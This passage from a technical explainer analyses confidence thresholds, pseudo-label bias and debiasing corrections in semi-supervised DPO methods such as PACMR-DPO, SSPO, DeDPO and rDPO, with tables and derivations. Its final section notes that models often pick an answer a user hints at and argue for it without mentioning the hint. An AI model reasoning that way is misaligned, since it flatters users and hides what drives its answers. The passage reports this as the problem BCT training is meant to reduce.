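Qu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, which require a gap of at least 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, respectively, in either direction. The earlier example with a probability of 0.69 passed at 0.60 but would fail at 0.70.

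How far training has to move the model to reach these gaps depends on β, because u is β times a difference in log-probabilities. At β = 0.1, training has to change the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 7 to pass τ = 0.55, 58 to pass 0.60 and 4,800 to pass 0.70. At β = 0.2, a factor of about 8 is enough to pass 0.60. If training brought every pair to its ideal gap, β would make no difference, since that gap is the log of the true odds whatever β is. A single pass over the data may not get that far, so a developer who changes β should choose τ again.

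### Fewer pairs, more accurate labels

Qu and colleagues measured how many pairs each threshold keeps and how often the pseudo-labels match the original human labels. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the number of correct pseudo-labels minus wrong ones per 100 pairs before filtering.

| Task | τ | Pairs kept | Pseudo-labels correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.55 | 85.27% | 79.97% | 51.1 |
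| TL;DR | 0.60 | 70.91% | 82.74% | 46.4 |
| TL;DR | 0.70 | 45.23% | 88.09% | 34.5 |
| HH | 0.55 | 76.68% | 71.49% | 33.0 |
| HH | 0.60 | 56.32% | 75.58% | 28.8 |
| HH | 0.70 | 27.72% | 83.59% | 18.6 |

These figures are probably optimistic. The judging model was trained on unflipped labels, unlike the models in the main experiments. Qu and colleagues also took the prompts for back-translation from the training data. If the tested pairs came from there too, the judging model had already been trained on their labels.

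Flipped labels lower a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, even a unanimous preference has the right label only 1 − ε of the time, so the ideal prediction under plain DPO never exceeds 1 − ε. With 40% flipped, the maximum is 0.60, and a threshold of 0.70 would exclude every pair. Some pairs probably still pass, because PACMR-DPO's weights can raise confidence above this maximum and a model can also memorise individual labels. Qu and colleagues don't report how many passed during the noisy runs.

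### Which threshold worked best

The next table gives the share of answers that beat plain DPO's, followed by the win-score.

| Task and share flipped | τ = 0.55 | τ = 0.60 | τ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 54.63% / 1.445 | 61.63% / 1.476 | 50.88% / 1.343 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 61.00% / 1.504 | 61.13% / 1.526 | 60.88% / 1.515 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 60.25% / 1.490 | 61.13% / 1.495 | 52.63% / 1.409 |
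| HH, 20% | 60.00% / 1.416 | 65.13% / 1.449 | 68.00% / 1.488 |
| HH, 30% | 73.00% / 1.579 | 74.00% / 1.608 | 65.38% / 1.516 |
| HH, 40% | 36.88% / 1.174 | 40.63% / 1.240 | 39.25% / 1.238 |

A threshold of 0.60 gave the best result in five of the six settings, by either measure. Its lead over 0.55 was consistent but small, and never exceeded the margin of about 0.07 in win-score that chance could produce. Its lead over 0.70 exceeded that margin in three settings. The evidence against 0.70 is therefore fairly good, but the results don't clearly favor 0.60 over 0.55.

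Qu and colleagues give the usual explanation, that a low threshold lets in unreliable pseudo-labels and a high one leaves too few. One can test this with the first table. If a correct label moves the weighting network in the right direction and a wrong label moves it equally far in the other, the net effect depends on the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones, which is proportional to coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1). That difference is largest at 0.55 on both tasks, so 0.55 should have worked better than 0.60. Removing the threshold might increase the difference further, because any group of pairs with more correct labels than wrong ones adds to it.

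Random variation between pairs offers a better explanation. Suppose each kept pair's gradient has the same average size but varies independently. The useful signal in a batch average is then proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, while the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

√coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

On TL;DR this is 0.554, 0.551 and 0.512 for the three thresholds, and on HH it is 0.376, 0.384 and 0.354. The lower two thresholds give nearly equal values, and 0.70 is 7 or 8% worse than 0.60. This pattern roughly fits the results. But the model is crude and uses accuracy figures from the clean-trained judge.

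A high threshold also removes most of the disagreements that consistency training is meant to correct. Based on coverage and the agreement rates reported earlier, pairs that pass the threshold but on which the two views favour different responses make up 7.6% of all TL;DR pairs at τ = 0.55, 4.2% at 0.60 and 1.0% at 0.70. Coverage falls by about half over that range, while disagreements fall by a factor of nearly eight. In an outer batch of 64 pairs, a threshold of 0.70 leaves on average less than one pair whose judgement the rewrite reversed, and training on the other pairs mostly rewards the model for being confident.

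If no pair passed the threshold, the weighting network would never be updated, and PACMR-DPO would be the same as the fixed-weight variant. A threshold of 0.70 gives results close to that variant's in the two settings where training the network had clearly helped. It keeps 0.044 of the 0.130 gain in win-score over fixed weights on TL;DR at 40% noise, and 0.022 of the 0.114 gain on HH at 30%. But on TL;DR at 20%, the run with τ = 0.70 scored 0.10 below fixed weights, which a lack of training signal can't explain. There was only one run per threshold, so chance is as plausible an explanation as any other.

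The effect of the threshold also depends on whether the developer averages the loss over the pairs that pass or over all pairs. Suppose 18 of 64 pairs pass and their losses add up to 9. Dividing by 18 gives 0.50, and dividing by 64 gives 0.14. When the developer divides by all pairs, a higher threshold also makes the update smaller. Qu and colleagues write the loss both ways in different equations.

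### Confident mistakes

A threshold improves the labels only to the extent that more confident judgements are more often correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on 70% of the pairs for which it predicts 0.70. We can check this roughly by subtracting one row of the first table from another, which gives the accuracy of the pairs between two thresholds. Pairs with a confidence between 0.55 and 0.60 had the right label 66% of the time on TL;DR and 60% on HH. Between 0.60 and 0.70, the figures were 73% and 68%. The judging model was somewhat underconfident on TL;DR and close to calibrated on HH, at least over this range.

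Moving τ easily corrects uniform overconfidence or underconfidence, but a model that is confidently wrong about one kind of pair is much harder to correct. Suppose a model learned from its annotators to favour longer answers, and that on 20 of every 100 pairs this produces a gap of 2, or a confidence of 0.88. Those pairs pass all three thresholds, whichever response is better. Raising τ increases their influence. If coverage falls from 71 pairs to 45, as it did on TL;DR, their share of the kept pairs rises from 28% to 44%. Confirmation bias can make this worse as training goes on.

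Confidence under the original prompt also gives no information about the rewrite. In the earlier example, where the rewrite lost the word "two", the model's prediction under the original prompt was 0.9 and correct, so the faulty rewrite would pass any of these thresholds.

A threshold drops the pairs that the model finds difficult. Some are nearly even, so people would split on them and a hard pseudo-label would exaggerate the preference. Others have a clear answer that the model hasn't learned to recognise, and it could learn most from these. Confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so the threshold drops both. The remaining pairs then no longer represent the whole population, which adds a selection bias to any estimate of the true risk.

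### FixMatch and adaptive thresholds

The rule has the same form as an earlier one for images, from *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020). There, a model classified a slightly shifted or mirrored copy of an unlabelled image. If the top class had a probability of at least 0.95, that class became the pseudo-label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the method reached 94.93% accuracy.

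The paper compared thresholds on one set of 250 labels. A threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error, 0.97 and 0.99 did almost as well, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The paper concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels mattered more than their quantity.

The PACMR-DPO results don't support the same conclusion for preferences. A well-trained image classifier can be both certain and right because people rarely dispute whether a photograph shows a frog, but they often disagree about which response is better. If all pairs were alike, the agreement of close to 80% between annotators in *TaP* would correspond to an η of about 0.89, and a calibrated model would never reach 0.95 on such pairs.

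A fixed threshold also excludes most examples early in training, while the model is still unsure. Sohn and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because labelled images dominate at first and pseudo-labels come in as the model improves. Later researchers saw it as a waste of data. According to *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024), *FlexMatch* (2021) sets a separate threshold for each class, with lower thresholds for classes that the model predicts less confidently. *FreeMatch* (2022) also replaces the fixed 0.95 with the model's average confidence on unlabelled data, so the threshold starts low and rises during training.

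Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the cut-off with a gradual weight. In a toy problem with four labelled points, they found that FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of those that FlexMatch used were wrong. Their method gives full weight to an example whose confidence c is at or above the average μ, and otherwise a weight of

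exp(−(c − μ)² / 2s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the confidences. With μ = 0.70 and s = 0.12, a pair at 0.60 would have a weight of 0.71 and a pair at 0.55 a weight of 0.46, so neither would drop out abruptly.

Class-specific thresholds have no obvious use for preference pairs, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. A threshold based on average confidence looks more promising. A fixed threshold of 0.60 admits no examples at the start of DPO, whereas an average would start at 0.50 and rise with the gaps. It would also adjust to a different β or to the lower confidence that flipped labels cause, but it would not help with confident mistakes. Qu and colleagues tested only fixed thresholds, so it is unknown whether an average-based threshold would improve PACMR-DPO.

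### A threshold learned from labelled pairs

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), by Lee and colleagues, uses a threshold differently, to label unpaired responses. An unpaired response has no reward gap, but it does have a reward, equal to β times the average log-probability of its tokens. SSPO estimates how the rewards of winning and losing responses are distributed in the labelled pairs, then places the threshold δ where it would misclassify the fewest of those responses. It then labels unpaired responses as winners if their reward is above δ and losers if it is below.

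This threshold assigns labels but doesn't exclude any responses. The loss for a pseudo-winner with reward r is −log σ(r − δ), which is steepest when r is just above δ, so the responses with the most doubtful labels produce the largest updates. SSPO limits the damage by training on the labelled pairs alone at first, then gradually shifting weight to the pseudo-labelled responses, up to their share of the data. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, that share is 97%.

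Lee and colleagues' theorem about a separating threshold requires the two groups of rewards to be very far apart. If both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their averages must differ by about nine standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee, with 95% probability, a threshold that separates all 611 winners from all 611 losers. Lee and colleagues report significant overlap between the groups early in training and describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation.

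In the main test, GPT-4-Turbo compared trained models' answers with reference answers, with a correction for length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Mistral-7B won. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the same reward as SSPO. In the rows marked "plus imitation", the model also learned to reproduce every unpaired response, without pseudo-labels.

| Method | 611 labelled pairs | 6,113 labelled pairs |
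|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO plus imitation | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SimPO plus imitation | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

Most of SSPO's advantage over DPO came from the additional text. Sorting that text into winners and losers added between 0.2 and 2.7 points, depending on the comparison.

The same experiments included Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, an earlier method that keeps only pairs with a confidence above 0.8. With 611 labelled pairs, it scored 14.9%, below plain DPO. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the threshold.

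### Counting votes instead of reading a probability

Agreement among repeated answers can replace the predicted probability as a measure of confidence. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to identify attributes such as the pattern of a suitcase from shop photographs. The model answered each unlabelled question seven times. The most common answer was taken as the consensus, and confidence was its share of the seven answers. Kulkarni then trained the model with DPO, using answers that matched the consensus as the preferred responses and the others as the rejected ones.

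| Threshold | Matching answers needed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 7 | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 7 | 85.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 of 7 | 83.1% |
| 0.8 | 6 of 7 | 82.5% |

This training raised accuracy above the initial 75.1% at every threshold, and an intermediate threshold, 0.5, was again the best. The differences between 0.5 and the others are too large to be explained by which 7,145 questions were in the test set, but Kulkarni reports one result per threshold and used the same test set to choose the best one.

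The way the method forms pairs may partly explain the peak. When all seven answers agree, there is no rejected answer and so no pair. A threshold of 0.8 leaves only items with exactly six matching answers, which give one pair each, while an item with four matching answers gives three. The strictest filter thus removes most of the examples on which the model contradicts itself, much as a high τ does in PACMR-DPO.

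Kulkarni also used the 0.5 threshold with a simpler method, which trained the model to reproduce the consensus answers without showing it rejected ones. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 78.5% with 1,000 unlabelled products, then fell to 66.5% as the number grew to 5,000, while DPO improved steadily over the same range. Kulkarni suggests that the small model's answers were too similar to one another, so retraining on them reinforced its early mistakes, and that the filter let those mistakes through because the model repeated them consistently.

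## Whether the loss is an unbiased estimate of the true risk

A pseudo-label that passes the threshold can still be wrong, and the consistency loss then trains the model to repeat the mistake. The loss is therefore not, in general, an unbiased estimate of the true risk.

### The error on one pair

Assume that the rewrite preserves η, so that people prefer the first response equally often in both views. The derivation needs one fact about the sigmoid:

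−log σ(−u′) = −log σ(u′) + u′

Changing a label from the first response to the second therefore adds u′ to the loss. The true risk under the rewritten prompt averages over both labels:

−η log σ(u′) − (1 − η) log σ(−u′) = −log σ(u′) + (1 − η)u′

The pseudo-label loss is −log σ(u′) if the label favours the first response and −log σ(u′) + u′ if it favours the second. Subtracting the true risk gives

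−(1 − η)u′ if the pseudo-label favours the first response

+ηu′ if it favours the second

The loss differs from the true risk by |u′| times the chance that a true label drawn for this pair would contradict the pseudo-label. It understates the risk by this amount when the two views agree and overstates it when they disagree.

In the earlier example, u′ was 0.3 and the pseudo-label favoured the first response. If η = 0.75, the loss is 0.554 and the true risk is 0.554 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.629. If the rewrite had reversed the judgement, with u′ = −0.3, the loss would have been 0.854 and the true risk would have been 0.779.

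The two views agree much more often than they disagree, so the errors don't cancel. On TL;DR at τ = 0.60, 17.3% of the pseudo-labels contradicted the human label, and 5.9% of the judgements changed direction under the rewrite. If every gap under the rewrite had size 1, and pseudo-labels were wrong equally often whether or not the views agreed, the average loss would be 0.37 and the true risk 0.52.

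A soft target p = σ(u) changes the error to (η − p)u′, with hard labels as the special cases p = 1 and p = 0. A soft target gives the exact risk if p equals η on every pair, which is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration. The pairs for which a calibrated model predicts 0.70 could be a mixture of pairs with η = 0.5 and pairs with η = 0.9. If u′ tends to be larger on the pairs with η = 0.9, the errors don't average to zero.

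The Kullback-Leibler loss used in *DAC-MR* isn't on the same scale as the true risk. The loss can fall to zero, while the true risk of a pair with η = 0.75 is always at least 0.562.

### What the bias does to training

A bias that was the same for every model would be harmless, because training only needs to know which model is better. This one depends on u′, which training changes. The slope of the true risk is σ(u′) − η, and the slope of the loss with a label for the first response is σ(u′) − 1. The difference always pushes u′ upwards. For a pair with η = 0.75 and a pseudo-label for the first response, the two quantities are:

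| Gap u′ | Pseudo-label loss | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.629 |
| 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.799 |

As the gap grows to 1.1, the loss and the risk both fall, so the loss is a useful guide for a model that is too cautious. Beyond 1.1, the loss keeps falling but the risk rises. At a gap of 3, the model has a higher risk than one that always predicts 0.5, though its loss is much lower.

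The bias can also reverse the ranking of two models. The length-biased model described earlier, with a gap of 10 on every pair, has a pseudo-label loss close to zero, but its true risk is about 4.0 if people prefer the longer response 60% of the time. A model that predicts 0.5 on every pair has a much lower true risk, 0.693, but a higher pseudo-label loss.

The confidence threshold adds a selection bias. If it keeps a share c of the pairs, the risk on the kept pairs differs from the risk on all pairs by

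(1 − c) × (risk on kept pairs − risk on dropped pairs)

Suppose half the pairs have η = 0.9, the other half have η = 0.5, and the model predicts η correctly in both views. The risk is 0.325 on the first half and 0.693 on the second, for an average of 0.509. The threshold keeps only the pairs with η = 0.9, on which the pseudo-label loss is 0.105. This loss is 0.404 below the average risk, with selection accounting for 0.184 of the gap and the chance of wrong labels for 0.220. Further training cannot reduce the model's risk, but its consistency loss would still fall if it became more confident.

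### Unlabelled pairs cannot remove the bias

No formula can correct this using unlabelled pairs alone. Two worlds could have the same prompts, rewrites and responses but opposite human preferences, so that η in one is 1 − η in the other for every pair. A developer would collect the same unlabelled pairs in both worlds, so anything calculated from them would have the same average in both.

But the true risk differs between the two worlds. With u′ = 0.3 and η = 0.75, it is 0.629 in the first and 0.779 in the second. The average of an unbiased estimate would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible. Requiring rewrites to preserve preferences doesn't help, because a rewrite that preserves η also preserves 1 − η.

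The argument also holds if the reversal affects only some pairs, such as those where the longer answer contains an error that only an expert would notice. A developer can reasonably reject a world in which people prefer gibberish to a clear answer, but to rule out every world with a partial reversal, they would already have to know the preference on every kind of pair. A pre-trained model may supply some of this knowledge, but the developer can't use the unlabelled pairs to confirm that it is right.

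Noisy labels do contain information about η, and in PACMR-DPO the model that makes the pseudo-labels has learned from them. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the first response is labelled as preferred with probability

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

Replacing η by 1 − η and ε by 1 − ε in this formula leaves q unchanged. For example, η = 0.1 with 80% of labels flipped gives the same q of 0.74 as η = 0.9 with 20% flipped. The developer can use the labels to tell these cases apart only if they know that the average error is below one half.

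That assumption is usually safe for human annotators, but it settles only the direction of the preference. A q of 0.74 could come from η = 0.74 with no flips or from η = 1 with 26% flipped, and for u′ = 0.3 the risks are 0.632 and 0.554 respectively. An average error rate also doesn't rule out errors concentrated on one kind of pair. Annotators who are wrong 70% of the time on a fifth of the pairs and 10% of the time on the rest have an average error of 22%, but their labels on that fifth still favor the wrong preference.

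### What DAC-MR proves

*DAC-MR*, the source of PACMR-DPO's consistency objective, contains theorems that seem to promise more. One of them concerns consistency used alongside labels, and it is the easiest to accept. Shu and colleagues consider a linear model that compresses inputs of d numbers into r numbers, using n examples from each of M tasks. Its complexity, which measures how easily it could fit random noise, is at most of order

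√(dr²/Mn)

If the alterations change the inputs in d′ independent directions, a perfectly consistent model has to ignore those directions, so d − d′ replaces d in the limit on complexity. When the alterations cover 75 of 100 dimensions, this limit halves. The model is then less likely to overfit its labels, provided that none of the ignored directions mattered. If one of them encoded whether the prompt included the word "two", the model could no longer use that information.

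When the outer objective has no labels, the argument depends on an assumption called expansion. Two examples are neighbours if their altered versions overlap or nearly do. (q, ξ)-constant expansion applies to every set of examples that has a probability of at least q and contains no more than half of any class. In each class, the set's neighbours outside the set must have a probability of at least ξ or the set's own probability in that class, whichever is smaller.

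If a model is right on most of a class and wrong on a sizeable part of it, many of the wrong examples have neighbours that the model gets right. The model is inconsistent on these pairs. So if a model is right on most of a class and rarely inconsistent, the part it gets wrong must be small.

Let R be the inconsistency rate, the share of examples for which at least one alteration changes the predicted class. Shu and colleagues state that the error rate is at most

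[κ/(1 − q) + 1/min(q, ξ)] R + 2κ max(q, R)/(1 − q)

where κ is at least 1 and measures how far the unlabelled examples differ from the training examples. With κ = 1, q = ξ = 0.1 and an inconsistency rate of 0.02, the two terms are each 0.222, so the bound is 0.44. With two equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 0.50.

With the same values of κ, q and ξ, the disagreement rates from PACMR-DPO make the bound uninformative. The 2.8% rate on HH gives a bound of 0.53, and the 5.9% rate on TL;DR gives 0.88. These rates come from one rewrite per prompt and only from confident pairs. Under the theorem, an example is inconsistent if any permitted alteration changes the answer, so the relevant rates are probably higher.

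A second version assumes that sets grow by a factor c: the neighbourhood of any set covering up to half a class must have at least c times the set's probability, up to the whole class. The error is then at most

[max(κ(c + 1)/(c − 1 − ξ), 3(c − 1)) + 1/min(ξ/(c − 1), ξ)] R

where ξ is now a free parameter. For κ = 1, c = 2 and ξ = 0.5, this is 8R, or 0.16 at an inconsistency rate of 0.02. It also implies that a perfectly consistent model makes no errors at all.

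### The constant classifier

Neither bound can be right. A classifier that puts every example in the same class is perfectly consistent, but with two equally common classes it is wrong half the time. The first bound would limit its error to 0.22, and the second to zero.

No assumption stated in the main text or the supplement excludes the constant classifier. The expansion condition describes only the data, and it holds easily if all examples within each class are neighbours. Only a lemma in the supplement would exclude the classifier. According to this lemma, if a class passes a consistency test, the model gives an answer other than its most common one on at least a fraction 1 − q of the class. The proof applies the lemma to classes where the most common answer is wrong. A constant classifier passes the test but always gives the same answer, so it is a counterexample to the lemma.

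The lemma's proof mistakenly applies expansion to the set of examples that receive the most common answer. This set can contain more than half of the class. For a constant classifier, it is the whole class, so it has no neighbours left within the class.

One can repair the result by assuming that the model's most common answer in each class is correct. The proof then doesn't need the faulty lemma, and the remaining steps give a bound of κ(2 max(q, R) + R), which is 0.22 in the example. But checking this assumption requires labels. The assumption plays the same role as the labelled example that Xie and colleagues needed in each separate group of linked inputs.

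In practice, the classifiers in *DAC-MR* usually learn from labels in the inner objective, so they are unlikely to give the same answer for every input. For domain adaptation, where the labelled and unlabelled images come from different sources, Shu and colleagues added the consistency loss only after ten passes over the data. Their good experimental results are therefore compatible with the gap in the proof.

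Even the repaired bound doesn't transfer well to preference pairs, because rewriting never links one pair to another. A set containing a third of the pairs in each class, along with all their wordings, has no neighbours outside itself, so expansion fails. Making expansion hold would require a distance measure that treats different questions with different responses as close.

The theorems also assume that every example has one correct class, which many preference pairs lack. They cover only the rate of mistakes, but the true risk also depends on the model's confidence. On pairs that do have one correct answer, a model that ranks 2% wrongly has a true risk of 0.33 if all its gaps have size 1, and 1.00 if they all have size 50.

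An upper bound is not an unbiased estimate. A bound of 0.44 holds both for a model that makes no errors and for one that is wrong 44% of the time, so lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the error. PACMR-DPO's recovery theorem doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes clean labels in the outer objective.

### Correcting pseudo-labels with a few true ones

A small random sample of true labels is enough to remove the bias. Suppose there are N pairs and a developer chooses n of them at random for people to label. For pair i, let ℓᵢ be the loss with the true label and ℓ̂ᵢ the loss with the pseudo-label. The corrected estimate is

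(1/N) Σ ℓ̂ᵢ over all pairs + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ) over labelled pairs

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *DeDPO* to train image generators on preferences. It gives an unbiased estimate of the true risk, however inaccurate the pseudo-labels are. Because the labelled pairs are a random sample, the average of ℓ̂ᵢ over them has the same expectation as the average over all pairs, so the two terms cancel in expectation. This leaves the average true-label loss on the labelled pairs, whose expectation is the true risk.

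If the average pseudo-label loss is 0.40 over all pairs, and the labelled pairs have an average loss of 0.42 with pseudo-labels and 0.60 with true labels, the corrected estimate is 0.40 + (0.60 − 0.42) = 0.58. The correction for one pair is zero when its two labels match. When they differ, it is the gap in the direction of the pseudo-label. The labelled sample therefore measures the error derived at the start of this section.

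The same method would work for the consistency loss in PACMR-DPO. The developer would compute ℓ̂ᵢ as before, from the judgement under the original prompt and the gap under the rewrite, and set it to zero for pairs that fail the threshold. A dropped pair in the labelled sample would contribute its entire true loss to the correction. This would remove the selection bias too, giving an unbiased estimate of the risk on rewritten prompts. Qu and colleagues had a few hundred clean pairs but used them in place of the consistency loss, so the combination remains untested.

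### The price of the correction

The correction rests on n labels, so it is noisy when n is small. Whether it is less noisy than using those labels alone depends on how informative the pseudo-labels are. A more general formula makes this clear:

(1/n) Σ ℓᵢ over labelled pairs + λ[(1/N) Σ ℓ̂ᵢ over all pairs − (1/n) Σ ℓ̂ᵢ over labelled pairs]

The bracketed term has an expectation of zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Setting λ = 0 ignores the pseudo-labels, and λ = 1 gives the formula in *DeDPO*. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) uses this kind of debiasing to make semi-supervised learning safe.

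Consider a model whose gaps all have size 1 and which ranks half the pairs correctly. Another model, the judge, supplies the pseudo-labels, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With a very large pool of unlabelled pairs, the variance per labelled pair is:

| Judge's accuracy | λ = 0 (true labels only) | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

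At λ = 0.6, 100 labels with a good judge give about the same variance as 156 labels without one. A judge that guesses doubles the variance at λ = 1. If the model in the example acted as its own judge in the same view, the pseudo-label loss would be 0.313 on every pair, so the bracket would always be zero and the variance would stay at 0.25.

Pham and colleagues rewrite their loss to show what happens to individual pairs. An unlabelled pair keeps its pseudo-label ẑ, which is 1 if the first response is preferred and 0 otherwise. A labelled pair with true label z gets the target

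ẑ + (N/n)(z − ẑ)

With a quarter of the pairs labelled, N/n is 4. If the pseudo-label is 0 and the true label is 1, the target is 4. If the pseudo-label is 1 and the true label is 0, the target is −3. At u = 0, a target of 4 produces an update seven times as large as an ordinary label does, which is how a few corrections make up for many uncorrected errors. But when the target is above 1, the loss falls without limit as u grows. A model flexible enough to adjust such a pair separately could keep lowering the training loss forever without getting any better.

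### DeDPO's experiments

The experiments used two text-to-image models, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, and two datasets of human preferences between images. People had labelled 1,250 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, labelled another 3,750. On a held-out sample, Qwen's choices matched people's choices about 80% of the time. The table gives PickScore, an automatic rating learned from human choices, for images generated from 1,632 test prompts.

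| Training | SD1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| DPO, human and Qwen labels | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| DeDPO, human and Qwen labels | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, the correction raised the score by about 0.2 points over plain DPO with the same labels, matching the score from training on 5,000 human labels. On HPDv2, the differences were tiny, and for SD1.5 the uncorrected version scored slightly higher. Quadrupling the number of human labels also made almost no difference on that dataset, so there was little to gain. Over 15 test runs with different random seeds, DeDPO's scores had a standard deviation below 0.01. If those runs varied only the generated images, the effect of the seed on training remains unknown.

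When Pham and colleagues held the human labels at about 1,200 and increased the pairs without human labels from 3,000 to 98,000, DeDPO's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Plain DPO's score peaked at 21.82 and then fell to 21.69. These results are consistent with the correction removing the harm from wrong pseudo-labels but not gaining much more from a fixed number of human labels.

Some results are harder to attribute to debiasing. CLIP, an older image-text model, matched the human choices only about half the time, so its labels were nearly random. On FiFA with SD1.5, DeDPO with CLIP's labels still scored 21.90, well above the 21.76 from human labels alone. The labels can't have supplied that gain, so perhaps the larger updates from the amplified targets helped, or the run was lucky. In the other three settings, DeDPO with CLIP's labels did no better than human labels alone.

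When the image model supplied its own pseudo-labels, which is the comparison most relevant to consistency training, the correction added only 0.02 to 0.05 points. Pham and colleagues expected a problem in this case because the proof requires pseudo-labels from a model that has not trained on the labelled pairs. A model that has memorised those pairs labels them correctly, so the correction shrinks towards zero. The errors on the unlabelled pairs remain, and the estimate is as biased as it was without the correction.

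A developer can avoid this by training the labelling model on one half of the true labels and computing the correction from the other half. Pham and colleagues say this satisfies the theory but makes both models considerably worse when labels are scarce. In PACMR-DPO the problem would be milder, at least at first, because the language model trains on noisy labels and a separate clean sample could provide the correction. The weighting network would still learn from that sample and might eventually overfit it.

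### Correcting for a known flip rate

When every pair has a label and some are flipped at random, a developer who knows the flip rate needs no clean sample. rDPO, introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), replaces the loss on each pair with

[(1 − ε)ℓ(recorded label) − εℓ(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The recorded label is the true one with probability 1 − ε and the opposite one with probability ε. In the average over these two cases, the true label's loss has coefficient (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, and the opposite label's loss has coefficient −(1 − ε)ε + ε(1 − ε) = 0. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss under the true label.

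For instance, suppose u = 0.8, the true label favours the first response, and 20% of labels are flipped. The loss on the true label is 0.371. The corrected loss is 0.104 when the recorded label is right and 1.438 when it is wrong, so its average is 0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × 1.438 ≈ 0.371, which equals the true-label loss.

The correction has to spread the two values apart, and the gap grows quickly with noise, from 1.33 at a flip rate of 20% to 4 at 40%. A developer would need 13.5 times as many labels at 40% as at 20% to get an equally precise average. At 50% the formula fails because the labels contain no information. The corrected loss also has no lower limit for a flexible model, as with DeDPO's amplified targets.

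An incorrect flip rate brings the bias back. If the developer assumes a rate of a when the true rate is ε, and the true label favours the first response, the expected error is

u(ε − a)/(1 − 2a)

Assuming a rate of 10% instead of 20% overstates the loss in the example by 0.1, and assuming 30% understates it by 0.2. The developer could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of labels, but that again requires true labels.

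A single error rate also describes systematic errors poorly. Pham and colleagues compared Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of which they had flipped at random, so the two sets were about equally accurate. Plain DPO scored below cDPO, IPO and Dr.DPO with the random flips (21.49) but above all three with Qwen's labels (21.71). They did not test rDPO, but its proof also assumes random flips.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single rate with an estimated flip probability for each pair. A pair with a probability of 0.5 has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the loss trains the model towards the opposite of the recorded label if the model's own preference is weak. This could handle errors concentrated on one kind of pair if the estimates correctly locate those errors.

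An unbiased loss doesn't guarantee a better model. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO clearly beat both DPO and cDPO, including with Llama-2-7B. But Qu and colleagues found that PACMR-DPO, whose outer loss is biased, had a higher win-score than rDPO even when they gave rDPO the true flip rate. The difference exceeded the margin for chance in five of the six settings. The high variance of rDPO's corrected loss may have hurt its performance more than bias hurt PACMR-DPO's.

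## Agreement on whole responses and on internal activations

Without preference labels or pairs of responses, a developer can still use the model's own response to one version of a prompt as the training target for another version.

### The model's own answer as the target

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), to stop models from following misleading cues. For example, when a user remarks that answer B looks right, models often choose B and argue for it without mentioning the remark.

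The developer fine-tunes the model to give its answer to the plain prompt when the same prompt also contains a cue. The loss on one example is

−log π(y | x̃) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x̃ is the cued prompt, y is the response the model generated for the plain prompt x before this training began, and yₜ is token t of y.

Chua and colleagues sampled y from the model's own predictions instead of taking the most likely response. Averaged over many samples, the loss is the cross-entropy with a soft target. This loss is lowest when the model answers the cued prompt as it used to answer the plain one. Suppose a question has two possible one-word answers, and the model gives the right one 90% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time with it. The average loss starts at 0.693 and falls to its minimum of 0.325 when the model is also right 90% of the time with the cue.

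PACMR-DPO restates the prompt, whereas BCT keeps every word and adds text that should be irrelevant. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, writes the requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model's behaviour and g changes something that shouldn't affect it, such as the user's stated opinion. Adding text avoids the risk that a translation drops an important word. It also makes clear that the target should come from the prompt without the added text.

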